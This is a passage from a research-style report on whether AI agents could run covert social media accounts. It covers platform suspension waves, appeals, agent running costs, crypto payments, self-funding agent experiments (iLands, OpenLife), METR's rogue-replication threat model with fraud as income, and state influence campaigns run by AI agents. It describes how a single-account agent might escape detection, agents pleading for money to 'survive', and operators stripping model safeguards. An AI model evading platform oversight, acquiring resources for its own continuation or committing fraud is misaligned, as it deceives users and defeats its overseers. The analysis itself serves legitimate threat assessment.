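Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the single-post test. The closest is the StratCom experiment from autumn 2025, in which Facebook was again hard to join and X easy. But X later removed most of the bots that had delivered the purchased engagement there. A platform that is easy to join may rely on catching bots afterwards, which a single-post test can't detect.

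X has tightened its enforcement further in 2026. PiunikaWeb lists a wave of bans for "inauthentic" behaviour in March, a large purge in April, and a campaign against AI-written replies that Bier calls "Iron Slopdome", parts of which were still to come in mid-May. X hasn't published error rates for these measures. Users complained in May that an anti-spam update was blocking them for automated or malicious activity, which suggests that some of the accounts it caught were run by people.

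### Fluent text and other clues

This evidence could mean that detection is falling behind. Botometer missed fox8 in 2023, when models were far weaker than today's, and the botnet was discovered only because it posted its own error messages. Text detectors barely improve TRACE-Bot. If a platform had to recognise an agent from its posts alone, a well-run agent would probably pass as a person most of the time.

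On the other reading, platforms don't need to judge the text. In the StratCom experiments, a far larger share of purchased bots disappeared within weeks in 2025 than in 2024, while language models were getting much better at writing. Platforms must have detected those accounts by something other than clumsy prose, most likely their behaviour and shared infrastructure. X's rule against scripting the website works the same way. To enforce it, X only has to establish that a program is controlling the browser, however human the posts sound.

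The second reading fits the evidence better for large operations, which have to reuse phone numbers, network addresses and routines across thousands of accounts. It is less certain for an agent with one account that posts a few times a day. Such an agent shares nothing with other bots, stays far below every rate limit and may have an unremarkable list of contacts. The platform would then have to recognise it only by how it operates the website or app, and no published test shows how reliably a platform can do this with a current AI agent.

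If a platform lowered its threshold and suspended every account that looked slightly mechanical, it would catch more single agents, but also people who use password managers, screen readers or scheduling tools, or who post at the same time every morning. The rarer covert agents are among a platform's users, the more people it would suspend by mistake for each agent it finds.

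## Mass suspensions, linked accounts and appeals

A platform that develops a better filter can apply it to every existing account as well as to new ones. It may then suspend thousands of accounts within an hour, including some that have posted without trouble for a year.

### Why suspensions come in waves

Suppose a popular posting program leaves a recognisable pattern in its requests, and nobody at the platform has noticed. Accounts that use the program pile up for months. Then an engineer spots the pattern and runs a filter for it over the whole platform, and every matching account is suspended at once. Operators who want to continue change their methods, and undetected accounts pile up again until the platform finds the next pattern. A platform may also delay suspensions on purpose and carry them out together, because an operator who loses every account on one day can't easily tell what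 gave the accounts away.

A wave of suspensions grows when a platform also suspends linked accounts. A platform can map its accounts as a network, connecting any two that share a detail such as a phone number or a device. If account A shares a number with B, and B shares a device with C, then detecting A can lead through B to C, even though A and C have nothing in common. Some connections are weak evidence, since students in one building share a network address and families share tablets. Suspending every connected account would remove many innocent people, so a platform presumably waits for several links or one strong one.

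X's February warning about automation also covered associated accounts, and Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) notes that X may suspend related accounts that it judges to belong to the same person. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) describes how Meta also expanded an investigation beyond a few harmless-looking advertisements that led to illegal material elsewhere, and disabled the accounts involved. Meta said it had also strengthened its detection of banned users who try to open new accounts.

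Human investigators look for the networks that are hardest to find. David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, earlier told Canadian MPs that influence operations' use of generative AI had had "little impact on our investigative capabilities". The networks can be quite small. The six that Meta reported removing in the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total, an average of roughly 240 each.

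An agent with several accounts may link them unintentionally, for example by running them all from one server and paying for everything from one wallet. An agent with a single account has this problem only if that account is banned and it opens a replacement, because anything it reuses can connect the new account to the banned one.

### X's suspensions in 2026

X told a committee of British MPs in March 2026 that it had suspended "799 million-and change" accounts during 2024 for spam and manipulation, according to Newsmax's *Russia Leads in Threats as X Drops 800M Accounts* (2026). That is about 2.2 million a day. X has only about 300 million monthly users, according to de Wolfe's *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*, so most of the suspended accounts can't have been established, active ones, and many probably lasted only a short time. X's representative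 said he was "quite confident" that the remaining accounts were authentic. The suspension total and the others below are X's own figures, and no outside auditor has confirmed them.

In mid-March, X suspended accounts around the world. Bier said a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them. Neither PiunikaWeb nor Roboin gives a total, so the remaining 1% could be a handful of accounts or many thousands.

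A deliberate purge began around 3 April, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). On 9 April, Bier said that X was suspending 208 bots a minute and that the number was rising. That is about 300,000 a day, roughly a seventh of the average rate for 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 2024 total probably includes many accounts that X caught soon after sign-up, while the April figure may cover only bots that were already active.

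In late July, X removed another 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). At April's rate, X would have removed that many in less than three and a half hours. Bier, who saw no political motive, said that most of these accounts had been posting about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies.

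Bier also described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X had blocked the previous method. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes his claim that X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, where the old Twitter would have let such a problem "fester for months". An unaided agent would have to be as persistent as the spammer, working out why its accounts had disappeared, usually without an explanation, and finding a different approach before its money ran out.

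X announced in October that it had suspended a further 13,000 accounts, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X linked these accounts to Iran, China and Russia.

None of these totals shows how many bots are left. Removing 42,000 accounts would matter far less if there were five million bots than if there were 45,000. X announced the removal of 1.7 million reply bots in October 2025, according to Social Media Today, and still found enough for another purge six months later. The same article cites outside analyses suggesting that X's bot problem worsened after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, although the university study it describes dates from 2023.

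### Meta's fake-account figures

Meta publishes more data than X, but its figures are also self-reported and unaudited. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Recent quarterly totals had ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. PPC Land (2026), citing figures from the video advertising trade body VAB, put the total for 2025 at about 3.5 billion, down from peaks of 6.5 billion in 2019 and 2021.

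Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts some accounts that aren't bots, such as a personal profile someone made for a pet or a business. It leaves out the millions of sign-up attempts that Meta says it blocks every day. Totals also rise and fall with the number of accounts that spammers try to create, so a high total may reflect strict enforcement, a large problem or both.

Meta says it found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. That percentage covers only accounts Meta acted against, so it doesn't measure the share of all fake accounts that Meta catches.

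Meta's estimate of prevalence is more useful. In a report under the European Union's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. The share rose slightly even though Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, up from 692 million in the third.

Meta's published figures are a poor guide to how long a fake account lasts once it escapes early detection, because they fit averages of both eight days and more than two years. For illustration, suppose Facebook has two billion daily users and a steady 5% of them, or 100 million, are fake. Meta removed about 12 million fake accounts a day in the last quarter of 2025. If every fake account faced the same risk of removal, the average one would last about eight days (100 million ÷ 12 million). But Meta says it often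 detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation. If it removed 99% of them that quickly, only about 120,000 a day would join the 100 million, and those would last more than two years on average (100 million ÷ 120,000 ≈ 833 days).

The second case is probably closer to the truth, at least broadly, because Facebook suspended the StratCom researchers' automated accounts immediately. If so, an agent on Facebook would face the greatest risk of suspension in the first minutes and much less risk afterwards. Investigators can still catch accounts that get past the automated filters, and they removed one Iranian network before it had built a real audience.

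### How long an account lasts

In the simplest model of survival, an account has the same chance of suspension, h, every day. Accounts then last 1/h days on average, and keeping N of them running takes an average of N × h replacements a day. With an illustrative daily chance of 2%, an account lasts 50 days and keeping 100 accounts running takes two replacements a day.

The StratCom experiment gives a rough idea of realistic values. The table below converts the share of purchased bots that disappeared within five weeks into a constant daily chance of disappearing. The daily percentage is also the number of replacements needed each day to maintain 100 such accounts.

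| Platform | Removed within five weeks (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | Implied daily chance of removal | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 4% | 0.1% | about 860 days |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.7% | 141 days |
| Facebook | 39% | 1.4% | 71 days |
| YouTube and Bluesky | 55% | 2.3% | 44 days |
| X | 82% | 4.8% | 21 days |
| VKontakte | 96% | 8.8% | 11 days |

These numbers are illustrative too. The TikTok figure extrapolates from five weeks of data to more than two years, and a single ban wave could invalidate it. An agent that posts without drawing attention should also last longer than these bots did. Even at X's rate, keeping 100 accounts running would take only about five new ones a day, costing a few cents at the prices in the same study. Someone who only needs a certain number of working accounts can treat suspension as a small running cost.

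The model also assumes that each account survives or fails independently, which is unlikely when platforms link accounts and suspend them in waves. Suppose an agent has ten accounts, each with a 50% chance of lasting a month. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If the platform always suspends them together, the chance is 50%. An average of five accounts survive in both cases, so the average doesn't reflect this difference in risk.

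Most real cases lie somewhere in between, but even a small shared risk makes losing every account much more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a wave of suspensions takes all ten accounts during the month, and that otherwise they survive or fail independently, with each account's overall chance of surviving still at 50%. The chance of losing all ten is then slightly over 10%, about a hundred times what it would be without the wave. Adding accounts hardly helps, because the wave would take those too. Spreading them over several platforms should help more, since each platform runs its own filters, but the agent would have to get through more kinds of sign-up.

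### What a replacement cannot restore

A replacement account has to earn its followers and reputation again. This may not have mattered much at first to the operators of the 42,000 reply bots, because a reply under a popular post gets readers even if its author has no followers. But an agent that wants people to return to its account, recognise its name and trust its posts would lose nearly everything it had built.

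Frequent suspensions also limit how large an audience can grow. If accounts gain ten followers a day and last 21 days on average, they will have about 210 followers each when the platform suspends them. If they last 141 days, they will have about 1,400. Real accounts tend to grow faster once they have an audience, so a short life reduces their audience even more than this calculation suggests.

An account's age is also hard to replace. An agent can buy an aged account for much more than a new one, but its history is somebody else's. Followers of a gardening account will notice if it starts posting about cryptocurrency. The agent could keep its own list of contacts and tell them about the new account, but a batch of messages from a new account looks like spam, and mentioning the old account's name may help the platform link the two.

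### People suspended by mistake

Platforms could suspend far more bots if they were willing to suspend more people by mistake. An account used only to read, like and save posts can look much like a dormant bot. Some people caught in X's March error said they had barely posted and used their accounts mainly for likes and bookmarks. The April purge removed private secondary accounts that people kept to follow or save adult material without connecting it to their names. According to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, some of these people lost collections they had spent years building, and X didn't say how many human users it had wrongly suspended.

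On 17 October 2026, Meta mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump protest group, for about 90 minutes during nationwide demonstrations. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that Meta first blamed a burst of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that a Claude tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* reports the group's reply that it had posted only "a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours. This contradicts Meta's first explanation but not its second, although the group rejected Meta's version of events altogether.

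Meta didn't say who ran the tool or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an agent or a simple research program. If the second explanation is right, an account can lose access because of how fast software reads, even if it posts rarely and people write the posts. An agent might easily read too fast, because its own output wouldn't look excessive.

Meta's "enforcement precision" averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so about one in eleven removals on Facebook was wrong. It would be wrong to apply these figures to fake accounts, because an earlier Meta statement, quoted by Social Media Today, defines the measure for removed content. The error rate for fake accounts must be far lower, or Meta would be wrongly banning close to a hundred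 million people a quarter. Even an error rate of 0.1% would have meant 1.1 million wrongful actions in the last quarter of 2025.

Filters can also fail suddenly, as X's did in March. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

Some platform safeguards protect honest users from wrongful suspension but also give a covert agent more time. One is to challenge an account before suspending it, as Twitter did with about 10 million accounts a month in 2018, according to Fortune (2018). An honest owner could then add a phone number and continue, but so could anyone who had bought a verification code. Another is to require stronger evidence. PPC Land reports that Meta bans an advertiser only when it is 95% certain of fraud, and that an advertiser can collect between 8 and 32 strikes for financial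 fraud before being banned. Banning an advertiser costs Meta revenue, which may partly explain these high thresholds.

### Appeals

A suspended owner usually starts by filling in an appeal form, which an agent could do as well as most people. Results vary. One X user caught in the July purge clicked a button to request a review and had the account back about 12 hours later. In March, others complained that X had rejected their appeals within seconds, or had emailed them to say their accounts were restored when they still couldn't use them. One said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier.

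Meta's appeals process has drawn similar complaints. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into several cases. One involved Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review.

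Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost its accounts after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta said that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

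The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered an account ban for the first time in June 2026. Its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld the ban because the user had made severe threats of violence against a journalist, but raised concerns about due process. Many members of the public had told the board that they couldn't appeal or never learned why Meta had disabled their accounts. Many also thought that no human had looked at their appeals. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, the board wants users to be able to submit written explanations when they appeal.

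Appeals that ask for a written explanation would favor an agent that can argue its case well. Automatic review also helps an agent because no person questions it. But if the platform asks for an identity document, a covert agent faces the same problem as with any identity check. A careful human reviewer may also find that the suspension was correct.

Publicity, which worked for Rodney, is even less use to a covert agent. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the organisation Women Help Women recovered its Instagram account only after a public campaign and national news coverage. The No Kings Coalition got an apology from a Meta vice-president within a day, and a US senator called for an investigation. An agent posing as a person can't invite reporters to look into its case without risking exposure. A declared agent could, but the reporters would probably want to speak to whoever is responsible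 for it.

### Eliza Labs and X

A banned user with a company behind it can sue, as Eliza Labs did after X suspended its account. Eliza Labs makes free software for building AI agents. Its founder, Shaw Walters, met with X at its headquarters in early 2025. He says that X then demanded that the company buy an enterprise licence for $600,000 a year, although it was already paying more than $20,000 a year in fees, according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*. Eliza Labs declined, and X suspended its account. By comparison, running the single busy account in the earlier example through X's ordinary API would cost about $500 a year.

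Walters says his company wrote to X week after week without a decision. He also alleges, in The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*, that X wanted technical details of the software in return for restoring the account. In August 2025, the company sued X in federal court in San Francisco. It accused X of using its market power to suspend a competitor after learning enough to launch similar products, as The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) reports. It asked for damages and the immediate return of its account.

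The case ended that December without a trial. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas dismissed the antitrust claims at Eliza Labs' request and "with prejudice", which means the company can't bring them again. Companies often drop claims this way after a settlement, but the dismissal doesn't show which side conceded or whether Walters' allegations were true.

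Eliza Labs could meet X's staff, negotiate over a licence, hire lawyers and file a complaint in its own name. An AI agent might draft the letters and the complaint, but the law doesn't treat it as a person who can sue or sign a contract. Its operator could sue over the suspension, but the account would then depend on the operator again.

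## Paying for it: running costs, payment methods and earned income

An agent that loses an account can usually open another for a few cents, but if it can't pay for its model, it stops working on every platform at once. In most known cases, the operator or a company that hosts the agent has covered this ongoing cost.

### The model bill

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging a little less than a word. Tokens the model writes cost more than those it reads, but an agent reads far more than it writes. Before each action, the surrounding program sends the model its instructions, its memory files and the relevant posts, and the model may return only a short reply and a command.

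Suppose an agent takes twenty actions a day, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 300 for each. It would read 200,000 tokens a day and write 6,000. In October 2026, the list price of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, was $1.36 per million tokens read and $4.18 per million written. At that price, reading would cost about 27 cents a day and writing 2.5 cents, which comes to about 30 cents a day or $9 a month.

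This assumes one model call per action, which is realistic if the agent uses an official interface. In a browser, publishing a reply can take ten steps, such as opening the page, finding the text box, typing and checking the result. The model often receives a new screenshot at each step. If each step uses as many tokens as one action did before, the cost rises tenfold to $2.97 a day, or $89 a month.

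The most capable models also cost several times more per token. At illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the agent would cost $35 a month with one call per action and $345 a month with ten.

An agent also pays each time it wakes up, even when it finds nothing to do. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents built on OpenClaw that have run on the open internet since spring 2026. The first initially woke every five minutes. Each of its dozens of overnight wake-ups cost a few cents, and most of its daily budget went on waking and going back to sleep. At the Mistral price, reading 10,000 tokens every five minutes would cost $3.92 a day, about 13 times as much as the twenty actions. The researchers solved the problem by lengthening the interval between wake-ups, and later let the agents set it themselves.

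Actual use can be much higher than the 206,000 tokens a day in the simple example. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 personal agents processed 17.5 billion tokens in four weeks, or about 2.6 million per agent per day. If nearly all of that was reading, each agent would cost about $3.60 a day at the Mistral price, slightly more than in the browser example. The comparison is rough because those agents did other work, such as debating on an internal forum and arranging introductions between people. Many providers give a discount on text the model has recently read, which could lower all these costs considerably.

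### One account and a hundred

The model is only part of the bill. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study what an agent would need to operate without a human sponsor. They call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue over a given period is at least equal to its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here R is revenue, and the costs cover the model, outside tools, rented machines, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

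The table below estimates a monthly budget for covert accounts on X. The figures for servers and internet connections are assumed round numbers, not quoted prices. The replacement costs use the removal rate and code prices given earlier.

| Monthly cost | One account | A hundred accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one call per action | $9 | $890 |
| Model, ten browser steps per action | $89 | $8,900 |
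| Rented server (assumed) | $10 | $100 |
| Internet connections (assumed) | $5 | $500 |
| Replacement accounts | $0.15 | $15 |
| Total with one call per action | $24 | $1,500 |
| Total with ten browser steps per action | $104 | $9,500 |

A declared account would also incur X's API fees, which were about $41 a month for the busy account in the earlier example. That is more than four times the model bill for an agent that makes one call per action.

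Replacement accounts are by far the smallest cost. If their price rose tenfold, running a hundred accounts would cost only $135 more a month.

Someone who runs a hundred accounts can also avoid most of the model cost by using one program for all of them instead of a separate agent for each. If that program reads the news once and writes 2,000 posts a day at 300 tokens each, the writing costs about $2.50 a day, or $75 a month for all the accounts. It is more expensive to have the model read the replies to each account and decide what to do next, which accounts that hold conversations need but a spammer may not.

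An owner with suitable hardware can avoid per-token charges by running an open-weight model at home. One of the six OpenLife agents runs on a local model, Gemma 4 26B. An agent without human help would have to rent the hardware.

### Cards, bank accounts and wallets

An agent that has $104 may still be unable to spend it. Banks and card companies open accounts for legal persons, meaning people and registered organisations. An agent is neither, so a model provider or hosting company that takes only cards will normally charge the operator's card.

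A cryptocurrency wallet avoids this problem. It is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate without anyone's permission, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the payment network. The money in it may be less secure, because companies that issue dollar-linked coins can freeze them.

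An agent can easily generate the keys for a cryptocurrency wallet, so Masumori and colleagues are wrong, in a narrow sense, to say that it can't obtain one on its own. But a new wallet is empty, and the large exchanges where people buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money ask for identity documents. An unaided agent therefore needs a first customer who pays in cryptocurrency.

The agent also needs suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. According to Qu and colleagues, some services that provide access to language models do, and so do a growing number of cloud hosts. These would cover the two things an agent can't do without, a model and a machine. The StratCom researchers found that sellers of fake engagement take cryptocurrency too. An agent that can pay only in cryptocurrency still has fewer suppliers to choose from, and may have no alternative if one closes its account.

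Mistakes are also more expensive when an agent has a wallet, because cryptocurrency payments are generally irreversible. One OpenLife agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. Liv came to no serious harm, but a similar mistake with a payment could empty an agent's wallet and end its run.

### Payment systems for agents

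Several companies launched payment systems for AI agents in 2025. Most of these systems assume that the agent is spending somebody else's money. In April, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that give an agent a substitute for a customer's card number, which it can use within limits the customer sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September, relies on "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy. A user can sign one in advance and doesn't need to be present when the agent makes the purchase. The seller can still check that a person authorised the purchase, and somebody can be held responsible if it goes wrong.

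The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced a different system, x402, in May 2025. When a program requests a page or service that costs money, the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a cryptocurrency payment attached, and the server then delivers the page or service. The buyer needs no card or customer account, and the seller can't tell from the payment whether the wallet belongs to a person, a company or an unaided agent. However, sellers can add their own identity checks, and the system works only with sellers that support it.

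Qu and colleagues give AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could pay without human involvement. That description fits x402 better. AP2 lets the person be absent during the purchase, but somebody still has to authorise it and provide the money.

Startups now advertise agents that operate without people. In *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, Koebler (2026) quotes a pitch for agents that have wallets and pay for things, where "no human approves any of it". A pitch isn't evidence that the product works. Even if the agents can spend money without approval, that doesn't show who put the money in their wallets or who would refill them.

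### iLands

The largest public attempt to make agents cover their own costs is iLands, an app that the startup PawLogic launched on 27 July 2026. PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, previously worked at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. A user describes a character, and the app turns it into an agent with its own memory, goals and budget. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), the agent can work for people, hire other agents, save its earnings or turn down jobs.

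The budget consists of "tokens", which on iLands are an internal currency, not pieces of text. In a statement shared by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026), Tang says 1,000 tokens are worth roughly $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Thinking, replying and using tools all reduce the balance, and at zero the agent goes dormant until somebody adds more tokens.

When Tang wrote the statement, there were more than 27,000 agents, each spending an average of about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. That is close to the 30 cents in the simple example above, and comes to about $186,000 a month for all of them. At that rate, a starting balance would last between 13 and 43 days. Only 173 agents were dormant, but this is weak evidence of how much agents earned, because many of the others must have been new and users could buy tokens for their agents. Tang also said that PawLogic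 was covering much of the computing cost.

The network grew quickly. The Indian newspaper Mint reported more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, and iLands counted 77,508 on 23 October. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that more than 700 agents had their own social media accounts, and by 23 October the company had counted 5,210 agents that had done something on X at least once. That count includes any agent with one successful post or profile change, so it doesn't show how many agents kept an account running or who had opened it.

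Many agents looked for money outside the app. In early September, journalists and academics began receiving emails from agents that offered work for small fees. Smith's *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes more than a dozen in three days, typically offering research for about $25. The first came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which had found a mistake in a poem on Smith's website. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists other offers, including a $20 fact check, descriptions of street-view images, and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. Some blocked agents reportedly also wrote to administrators.

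Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about 40 such emails in a week. Most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. An agent contacted Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, about a $20 portrait and called the payment vital to its survival. Another agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, according to Infobae.

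Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". PawLogic also added an unsubscribe link. Tang's statement may well be true, but the agents didn't necessarily come up with the campaign unaided. PawLogic had given them budgets that shrank with every action, a way to send email, and addresses on a company domain. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write and whether several could contact the same person. Under those conditions, thousands of agents with similar models and the same shortage of money could easily have arrived at the same idea without being told to.

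The company provided nearly everything else, including the app, the agents' memory, access to the models and much of the money to pay for them. Users provided the characters, and some kept their agents going by buying tokens or recruiting friends. PawLogic says that an agent keeps what it earns, but a token balance is an entry in the company's records. If PawLogic shut down, even agents with full balances would stop.

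Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* ("How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks") follows Lelo, an agent that a Croatian journalist created on 1 October. Lelo started with 5,000 tokens and ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model. It offered custom jokes and caricatures, and sold a caricature to another user for 250 tokens. After 11 days, it had earned 1,050 tokens, spent 6,050 and gone dormant. At that rate of spending, it would have needed to sell more than two caricatures a day to break even. Waking it up would cost about $3.

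Some agents did much better. iLands features one that won a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility, one that licensed two songs for $100, and one that earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. At 23 cents a day, $105 would keep an agent running for about 15 months. An agent this cheap can therefore keep running on very little honest income, at least while the company pays part of the bill.

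But the company selected and reported these successes itself, from a network of more than 77,000 agents. Payments between agents don't help the network as a whole, because they only move tokens between balances, and the work uses up more tokens. Some outside customers also seem to have paid because the seller was an AI. One featured agent got a paid commission after writing to a philosopher, and the exchange started a public debate about AI agency. Agents that send similar letters once they are common probably won't get the same response.

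### Other attempts at honest work

OpenLife gave its agents much more money and published a fuller account of what happened. The agents started with a balance of $600 and were supposed to earn enough to continue. None did before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first sale came on day 85, in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 (a third of one day's allowance) for a book of essays by the agent sami.

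The researchers had also created accounts for the agents and repaired failures, so the agents had human help even with this sale. OpenClaw's standard instructions told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, but the researchers removed this passage in late April, about seven weeks before the sale. The agents became much more active after this change but still didn't become self-supporting, so a lack of permission wasn't what held them back.

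Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Mass posting attracted few readers, and some ways of making money were closed to the agents. They also found that a model that competently solves assigned problems is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. If that is right, models could keep improving at assigned tasks for some time before an agent could reliably support itself.

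An agent called Kudzu, which ran on a laptop, emailed the news site 404 Media in August 2026 to say that it had earned nothing and that its creator had spent $147.17 on computing. "Six markets priced my labor at zero," it wrote, because other software already did the same things for free. The site had only the agent's word for this, but the explanation is plausible because an agent built from a public model has little to sell that customers couldn't get from the model directly.

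Agents have also struggled to do paid work well. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably too low for late 2026. But an agent that does better work still has to find customers and collect payment to earn money.

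### METR's argument and income from fraud

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was much less reassuring in 2024. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, it considered AI agents that escape human control, copy themselves and buy their own computing power. It did not think the need for revenue would decisively stop them from growing to a large scale.

METR's main example was business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money. METR estimated that capable agents with 5% of this market could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it did not test whether any agent could win that share from the criminals already in the business.

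The failures of honest agents in 2026 don't refute this argument, because an honest agent has to find somebody who wants what it sells, while a fraudulent one only needs a victim who believes a false story. Language models are good at writing such stories, and in RepliBench they had some success at persuading simulated people to hand over money. No open trial has measured what agents could steal from real people, and researchers could hardly run one ethically.

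A social media account also needs far less money than the sums METR discussed. A single $1,000 fraud would cover the $104 monthly budget for more than nine months. For an agent with one account, METR's conclusion would hold even if agents were mediocre at crime, as long as they succeeded at one or two such frauds a year.

Fraud brings problems that honest work doesn't, though. Business email compromise usually ends in a bank transfer, so the agent would need a bank account, and criminals often recruit people to provide one. Fraud that pays in cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank account, but victims complain, police trace payments, and exchanges can freeze the proceeds. A commercial model may also refuse to take part, as it may refuse to forge an identity card.

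### Payouts from platforms

An agent could also earn money from a platform that shares its advertising revenue with people who post there. It would only need to attract views, not find or deceive a client. The Indian Express' *Sick of AI slop?* cites an estimate by Kapwing, a video-editing software company, that one of the most popular YouTube channels of low-quality AI videos earned $4.25 million a year. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* describes a network of more than 200 websites that publish AI-written articles to collect advertising money.

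An agent could cover its costs with much smaller successes. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It earned roughly ten cents a post, while an action costs about 1.5 cents at the Mistral price. This is only one report, and the income may not have lasted beyond that week. Platforms have begun to remove such material, and Google researchers described a video service that had deleted 130,000 low-quality channels in six months.

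Platform payouts are the hardest of the three kinds of income for an unaided agent to collect, though they may be the easiest to generate. Customers and fraud victims can send cryptocurrency to a wallet, but platforms that share advertising revenue generally require a verified identity and a bank account. Even if an agent made every video on a profitable channel, the money would go to the person named on the account.

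## Cases in which AI agents have run accounts on real platforms

In nearly every documented case of AI agents keeping accounts on a real platform, including the agents on iLands, a person or company paid the costs and often supplied the accounts too. The boldest claim of independence, which concerns sign-up rather than funding, came in September 2026, when US officials said that agents working for Iran and others had opened their own accounts on four large platforms.

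### The New York Times report

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents in covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarises the claims. The groups modified Chinese open-weight models and built agents from them. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including opening the accounts.

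If the officials are right, agents have completed sign-up on four large platforms, which normally involves phone checks and CAPTCHAs. This is plausible, because the StratCom researchers' program completed sign-up on three of the four, and an agent could have done the same with its operator's money. But people may have opened or bought some of the accounts before the agents took over.

The claim that agents did nearly everything rests largely on officials whom the newspaper didn't name. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that officials and researchers described the campaigns as relatively crude, and that agents carried out "nearly the entire process". The Israeli news site ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* ("The 'bot armies' of Iran and China, the fear in the US") went further, saying that the campaigns were completely autonomous and no longer needed a human operator in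 the background. But the same article describes operators removing safeguards from the models and connecting the models to agent software.

Unnamed officials may well have good evidence, since intelligence agencies can learn things about an operation that platforms can't. Outsiders can't check that evidence without the AI agents' logs or a list of the accounts. For the Iranian campaign, though, they can compare the officials' claims with a description from the company that removed many of the accounts.

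### The same Iranian accounts, as Meta described them

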